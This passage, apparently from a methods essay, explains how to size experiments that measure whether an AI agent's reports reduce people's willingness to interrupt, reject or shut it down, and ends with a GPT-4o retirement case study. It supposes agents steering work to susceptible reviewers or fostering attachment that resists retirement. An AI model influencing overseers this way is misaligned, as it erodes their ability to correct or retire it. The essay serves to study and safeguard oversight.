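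The design effect gives a first approximation of the sample size a study needs. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* confirms that the formula applies to yes-or-no outcomes when clusters are equal in size. But *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises care with small samples and rare outcomes, and suggests simulating the study to find its power.

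With 30 developers in each group, the company falls far short of 674. Even with unlimited runs, the smallest fall it could reliably detect would be from 5% to about 1%.

Randomising runs instead of developers avoids most of this problem, because it compares each developer with themselves. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) shows that the design effect in a balanced study of this kind is 1 − ρ, so clustering slightly reduces the number of runs needed. The paper derives this result for continuous outcomes, but as a rough guide, the company would need about 6,100 runs per group. Sixty developers could provide these if each watched about 200 runs.

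The drawback is the carry-over between cases that Raji and Liu describe, which shrank the estimate from −10 points to −6 in the earlier example. A small company may therefore have to choose between getting a precise estimate and measuring the right quantity. Reporting a large number of decisions without disclosing that choice would be a mistake.

### When only one case in ten warrants correction

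Counting every run also wastes data. Suppose one run in ten is flawed, and developers never interrupt sound runs but interrupt 50% of flawed runs after neutral reports and 40% after the agent's own reports. The overall interruption rate falls from 5% to 4%, as before, but the whole change occurs in the flawed tenth of the runs.

If the company knows which runs are flawed, it can compare 50% with 40% directly. That takes 385 flawed runs per group, which would be found among 3,850 ordinary runs. This is fewer than 6,742 because chance differences in the number of flawed runs no longer affect the comparison. But someone has to audit all those runs to find the flawed ones, and detecting a smaller influence takes many more. A fall from 50% to 45% would require about 1,560 flawed runs per group, and so an audit of 15,600.

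Planted flaws help because the company knows where they are and can make them more common.

| What the company compares | Independent runs per group | Developers per group, at 50 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions of all runs | 6,742 | 796 |
| Interruptions of flawed runs, one in ten flawed | 3,850 | 108 |
| The same, with planting to make one in five flawed | 1,925 | 73 |
| The same, with planting to make half flawed | 770 | 52 |

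The last column assumes that ρ is 0.1 for flawed runs too. Raising the share of flawed runs from one in ten to one in five cuts the number of developers needed by a third. Raising it further to a half cuts the number by less and risks making everyone suspicious. Even the design in the last row needs more than the company's 30 developers per group, so planting flawed runs reduces the clustering problem but doesn't solve it.

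### "No effect found" and "effect shown to be small"

A company would often like to show that its agent has hardly any influence. An experiment that finds no statistically significant difference doesn't show this, though researchers often conclude that it does, as Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests*. A very small study can easily miss a real influence, so if this result were enough to certify an agent, running a very small study would be the easiest way to do it.

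*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no test can establish that an influence is exactly zero. A test can only show that the influence is smaller than a stated amount, called the equivalence margin. Lakens describes the standard method, two one-sided tests. With a margin of one percentage point, the company runs one test to see if it can reject a fall of one point or more, and another to see if it can reject a rise of one point or more. If it rejects both at the 5% level, it can conclude that the influence lies within the margin. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −1 and +1 percentage points.

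The table shows four possible results, assuming independent decisions and a 5% correction rate with the neutral report.

| Decisions per group | Estimated influence | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −0.4 | −2.6 to +1.8 | No effect found, but a large one is possible |
| 8,100 | −0.2 | −0.8 to +0.4 | Influence smaller than the margin |
| 8,100 | −0.8 | −1.3 to −0.3 | Influence exists and may exceed the margin |
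| 50,000 | −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.2 | Influence exists but is smaller than the margin |

The first and last studies both found an influence of −0.4 points. The first provides no reassurance, but the last supports a strong claim even though its result is statistically significant.

If the true influence is zero, the sample size for 80% power is

n = (z_{1−α} + z_{1−β/2})² × 2p(1 − p) / margin²

The company halves β because both tests have to succeed. For a margin of one point at a 5% base rate, n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.095 / 0.01² ≈ 8,100 independent decisions per group. With 50 decisions per developer and ρ = 0.1, each group needs about 48,000 decisions from about 960 developers.

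Assuming that the influence is exactly zero is also optimistic. If the agent's reports really lower the correction rate by half a point, the company needs about 22,400 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of showing that this drop is within the margin. A company that cares only about falls in correction can drop one of the two tests, and would then need about 5,900 decisions per group if the true influence is zero.

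The earlier specification set a margin of 5 percentage points for warranted corrections. If reviewers reject 60% of flawed requests, showing that the influence is within that margin takes about 1,600 flawed requests per group. This is demanding but feasible with planted flaws, at least if the company randomises requests.

A wider margin requires less data, so people who want a reassuring answer shouldn't be the only ones choosing it. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes how back pain researchers chose a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale because patients who changed by that much said they felt slightly better. The company could similarly base its margin on the damage that flawed merges would do. If it expects 1,000 flawed requests a year, a margin of 5 percentage points means accepting up to 50 more flawed merges a year because of the agent's summaries. No experiment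 can determine whether 50 is tolerable, which depends on what the flaws do and who suffers from them.

### When nothing happens at all

Sometimes a study records no failures to correct the AI system. Suppose developers watch 300 runs in which the agent is deleting files it shouldn't, and they stop it every time. The company would like to report that developers always stop the agent in this situation.

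If the true rate of missing were 1%, the probability of no misses in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 1% is about the highest rate compatible with the data at the usual 95% level. By the rule of three, when there are no events in n trials, the upper limit for the rate is about 3/n. To put the limit at one in a thousand, the company would need 3,000 runs without a miss.

Clustering weakens this result as well. If six developers watched 50 runs each and ρ is 0.1, the 300 runs provide only about as much information as 51 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 6%.

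The rule applies to each group separately, so seeing no shutdowns in either group doesn't show that both have the same shutdown rate. If nobody shuts the agent down in 300 decisions based on its own reports and 300 based on neutral ones, the estimated influence is zero, but the agent could still be preventing most of the shutdowns that would otherwise have happened. Even if neutral reports led to a shutdown in one decision in 500 and the agent's reports never did, a study of this size would have about a 55% chance of recording no shutdowns.

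### Why small studies that find something exaggerate it

A company with little data may still run a small study and hope for a clear result. Suppose the agent's reports actually lower interruptions from 5% to 4%, and the company tests this with 500 independent runs per group. Chance alone typically moves the difference by about 1.3 points, so the result is significant only if the estimated change is at least 2.6 points. Since the true change is one point, any significant estimate will be at least two and a half times too large.

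| Runs per group | Chance of a significant result | Average estimate among significant falls |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12% | 3.2 points |
| 6,742 | 80% | 1.1 points |

About 3% of the small study's significant results would even point the wrong way and suggest that the agent's reports make people interrupt more.

The exaggeration comes from selective publication. If all small studies were published, whatever they found, their average would be about right. Naqvi and colleagues therefore advise treating published effects as upper bounds, and planning a new study around the lower end of a published interval instead of the point estimate. The robot experiment by Horstmann and colleagues reported an effect of 28 points, with an interval from about 13 to 43. Repeating it would take about 24 people per group to detect an effect of 28 points, but about 70 to detect one of 13.

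### Averages that hide a few susceptible people

Two companies each have 100 reviewers, and at both, the agent's summaries lower the rejection rate for flawed requests by an average of 2 percentage points. At the first company, every reviewer becomes 2 points less likely to reject a flawed request. At the second, five reviewers become 40 points less likely to do so and the other 95 don't react, which gives the same average (5 × 40 / 100 = 2).

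The second company has a worse problem if anyone can choose who reviews what. If an agent can request a reviewer and its training rewards merges, it could learn to send its work to those five people. Its influence on correction would then be −40 points instead of −2, even though the reviewers themselves had not changed.

In the robot experiment, 13 of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on. Those 13 may have been easily moved and the other 30 immovable, or all 43 may have had roughly a 30% chance of giving in. A study in which each person decides only once can't distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so would require several decisions from each person.

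The company needs about 17 flawed requests with each kind of report to find out whether one reviewer's rejection rate falls from 50% to 10%. If it tests all 100 reviewers this way, it should find about four of the five susceptible ones. It will also flag two or three others by chance, because it is running 100 tests. Retesting everyone flagged will clear most of these false positives. The individual results are more useful than an average across reviewers, because the company can give those who are still flagged a neutral report or a second reader.

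Uneven susceptibility also limits the advantage of randomising runs or requests within each person. Vierron and Giraudeau assume that the treatment has the same effect everywhere. If the effect varies between people, a study of 60 people may measure the effect on those 60 very precisely but predict it poorly for the next 60, because the sample may include several highly susceptible people or none.

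### Committees

A single reviewer can reject a pull request, but a committee or board usually decides whether to withdraw a whole system. Influence on the group's members doesn't translate directly into influence on the group's decision.

If a board of seven decides by majority and its members vote independently, the same 10-point fall in each member's probability of voting for a shutdown can have quite different results, depending on the starting probabilities.

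| Each member votes for shutdown, neutral report | Each member, agent's report | Board votes for shutdown, neutral report | Board, agent's report | Influence on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 71% | 50% | −21 points |
| 90% | 80% | 99.7% | 96.7% | −3 points |

Majority voting magnifies the influence when the board is nearly evenly divided and absorbs it when nearly everyone agrees.

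Real members also persuade each other. Suppose the agent's report makes the chair 40 percentage points less likely to favour a shutdown and directly affects nobody else. The average influence on the seven members is less than 6 points, but if the others follow the chair, the influence on the board's decision is 40 points. A company that showed each member the report in private and averaged their reactions would miss this larger effect.

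Randomising within the board doesn't work either. If four members read the agent's report and three read a neutral one, they will discuss both before voting, so the three no longer form a comparison group unaffected by the agent's report. Raji and Liu don't model this, because each of their cases goes to a single judge, but they call for further experiments with several decision-makers.

Researchers therefore have to randomise whole committees, and each committee supplies one decision. Detecting the fall from 71% to 50% would take about 81 committees per group, or more than 1,100 people in all. If members also recorded a private vote before the discussion, researchers could see how much of the influence was already present and how much spread through the conversation.

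A company has only one board. It could run the experiment with mock committees of managers, but their members would know that nothing was at stake.

### Decisions that happen once

When a board decides whether to retire a particular model, we observe only one of Y(1) and Y(0). No other board faces the same choice, so there is nothing to average over, and gathering more data about that decision doesn't change this. Any claim about influence has to rest on the mechanism, on similar decisions, or on bounds.

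OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, is the best-known case. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. One wrote in a Reddit post, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company removed it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

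OpenAI did so six months later, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model, users mourn loss of their romantic companion* reports that a petition to keep the model gathered over 20,000 signatures, but the retirement went ahead. Some business customers kept access within customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The campaign was still going in October, when a Chinese news report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), described supporters asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others could run it.

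The removal in August may not count as a correction, because OpenAI was replacing an old product with a new one, but safety was part of the background. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements and had already rolled back one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for being too flattering.

It is plausible that months of warm replies made some users attached to GPT-4o, that their attachment led them to protest, and that the protest led OpenAI to relent. OpenAI says it restored the model after some subscribers said they needed more time and preferred its conversational style and warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Experiments with robots suggest a similar effect. Horstmann and colleagues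 describe an earlier study in which people hesitated three times as long to switch off a robot that had been agreeable and made intelligent suggestions during a game.

None of this shows how much the attachment mattered, because the protest had other causes. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described dependence on it for work, and some did both. Many users objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts are also clustered, since they came from only 381 accounts, and they cover only people who felt strongly enough to post. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, points to a commercial motive for bringing the model back. OpenAI also restored access to GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which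 suggests that warmth was not the only consideration.

Bounds slightly narrow the possible values of the influence on a single decision. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and then reversed the withdrawal, so Y(1) = 0 for the decision whether to keep it withdrawn. Compared with an equally capable model with a plainer manner, GPT-4o's influence was −1 if OpenAI would have kept the plainer model withdrawn, and 0 if it would have restored that model too. The influence can't be +1, but nothing observed distinguishes −1 from 0.

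The dates also limit how large the effect could have been. GPT-4o left ChatGPT for good 190 days after its first removal, so its warm manner can't have delayed its retirement by more than that, and may not have delayed it at all. If worry about users' attachment helped persuade OpenAI to remove the model in August, that warmth may even have led to an earlier retirement.

The remaining evidence comes from similar decisions, which had different outcomes. Protest preceded a reversal in August 2025 but not in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and improved the replacements, and most of GPT-4o's users had switched to them. Any of these could explain the difference. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users also complained in November 2026 about that model's coming retirement, and that some called its successor inferior. Part of the reaction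 to GPT-4o's removal may therefore have been the usual response to losing a familiar model.

Companies can make the next decision to retire a model easier to interpret. Before announcing it, the people responsible could read a neutral account of the model, record their decision and reasons, and list the facts that would change their minds. If they later reverse the decision because of a listed fact, such as customers being unable to move their work in time, there is less reason to suspect that the model's influence on its users caused the reversal. There is more reason to suspect this if they reverse the decision for a reason they had ruled out in advance.
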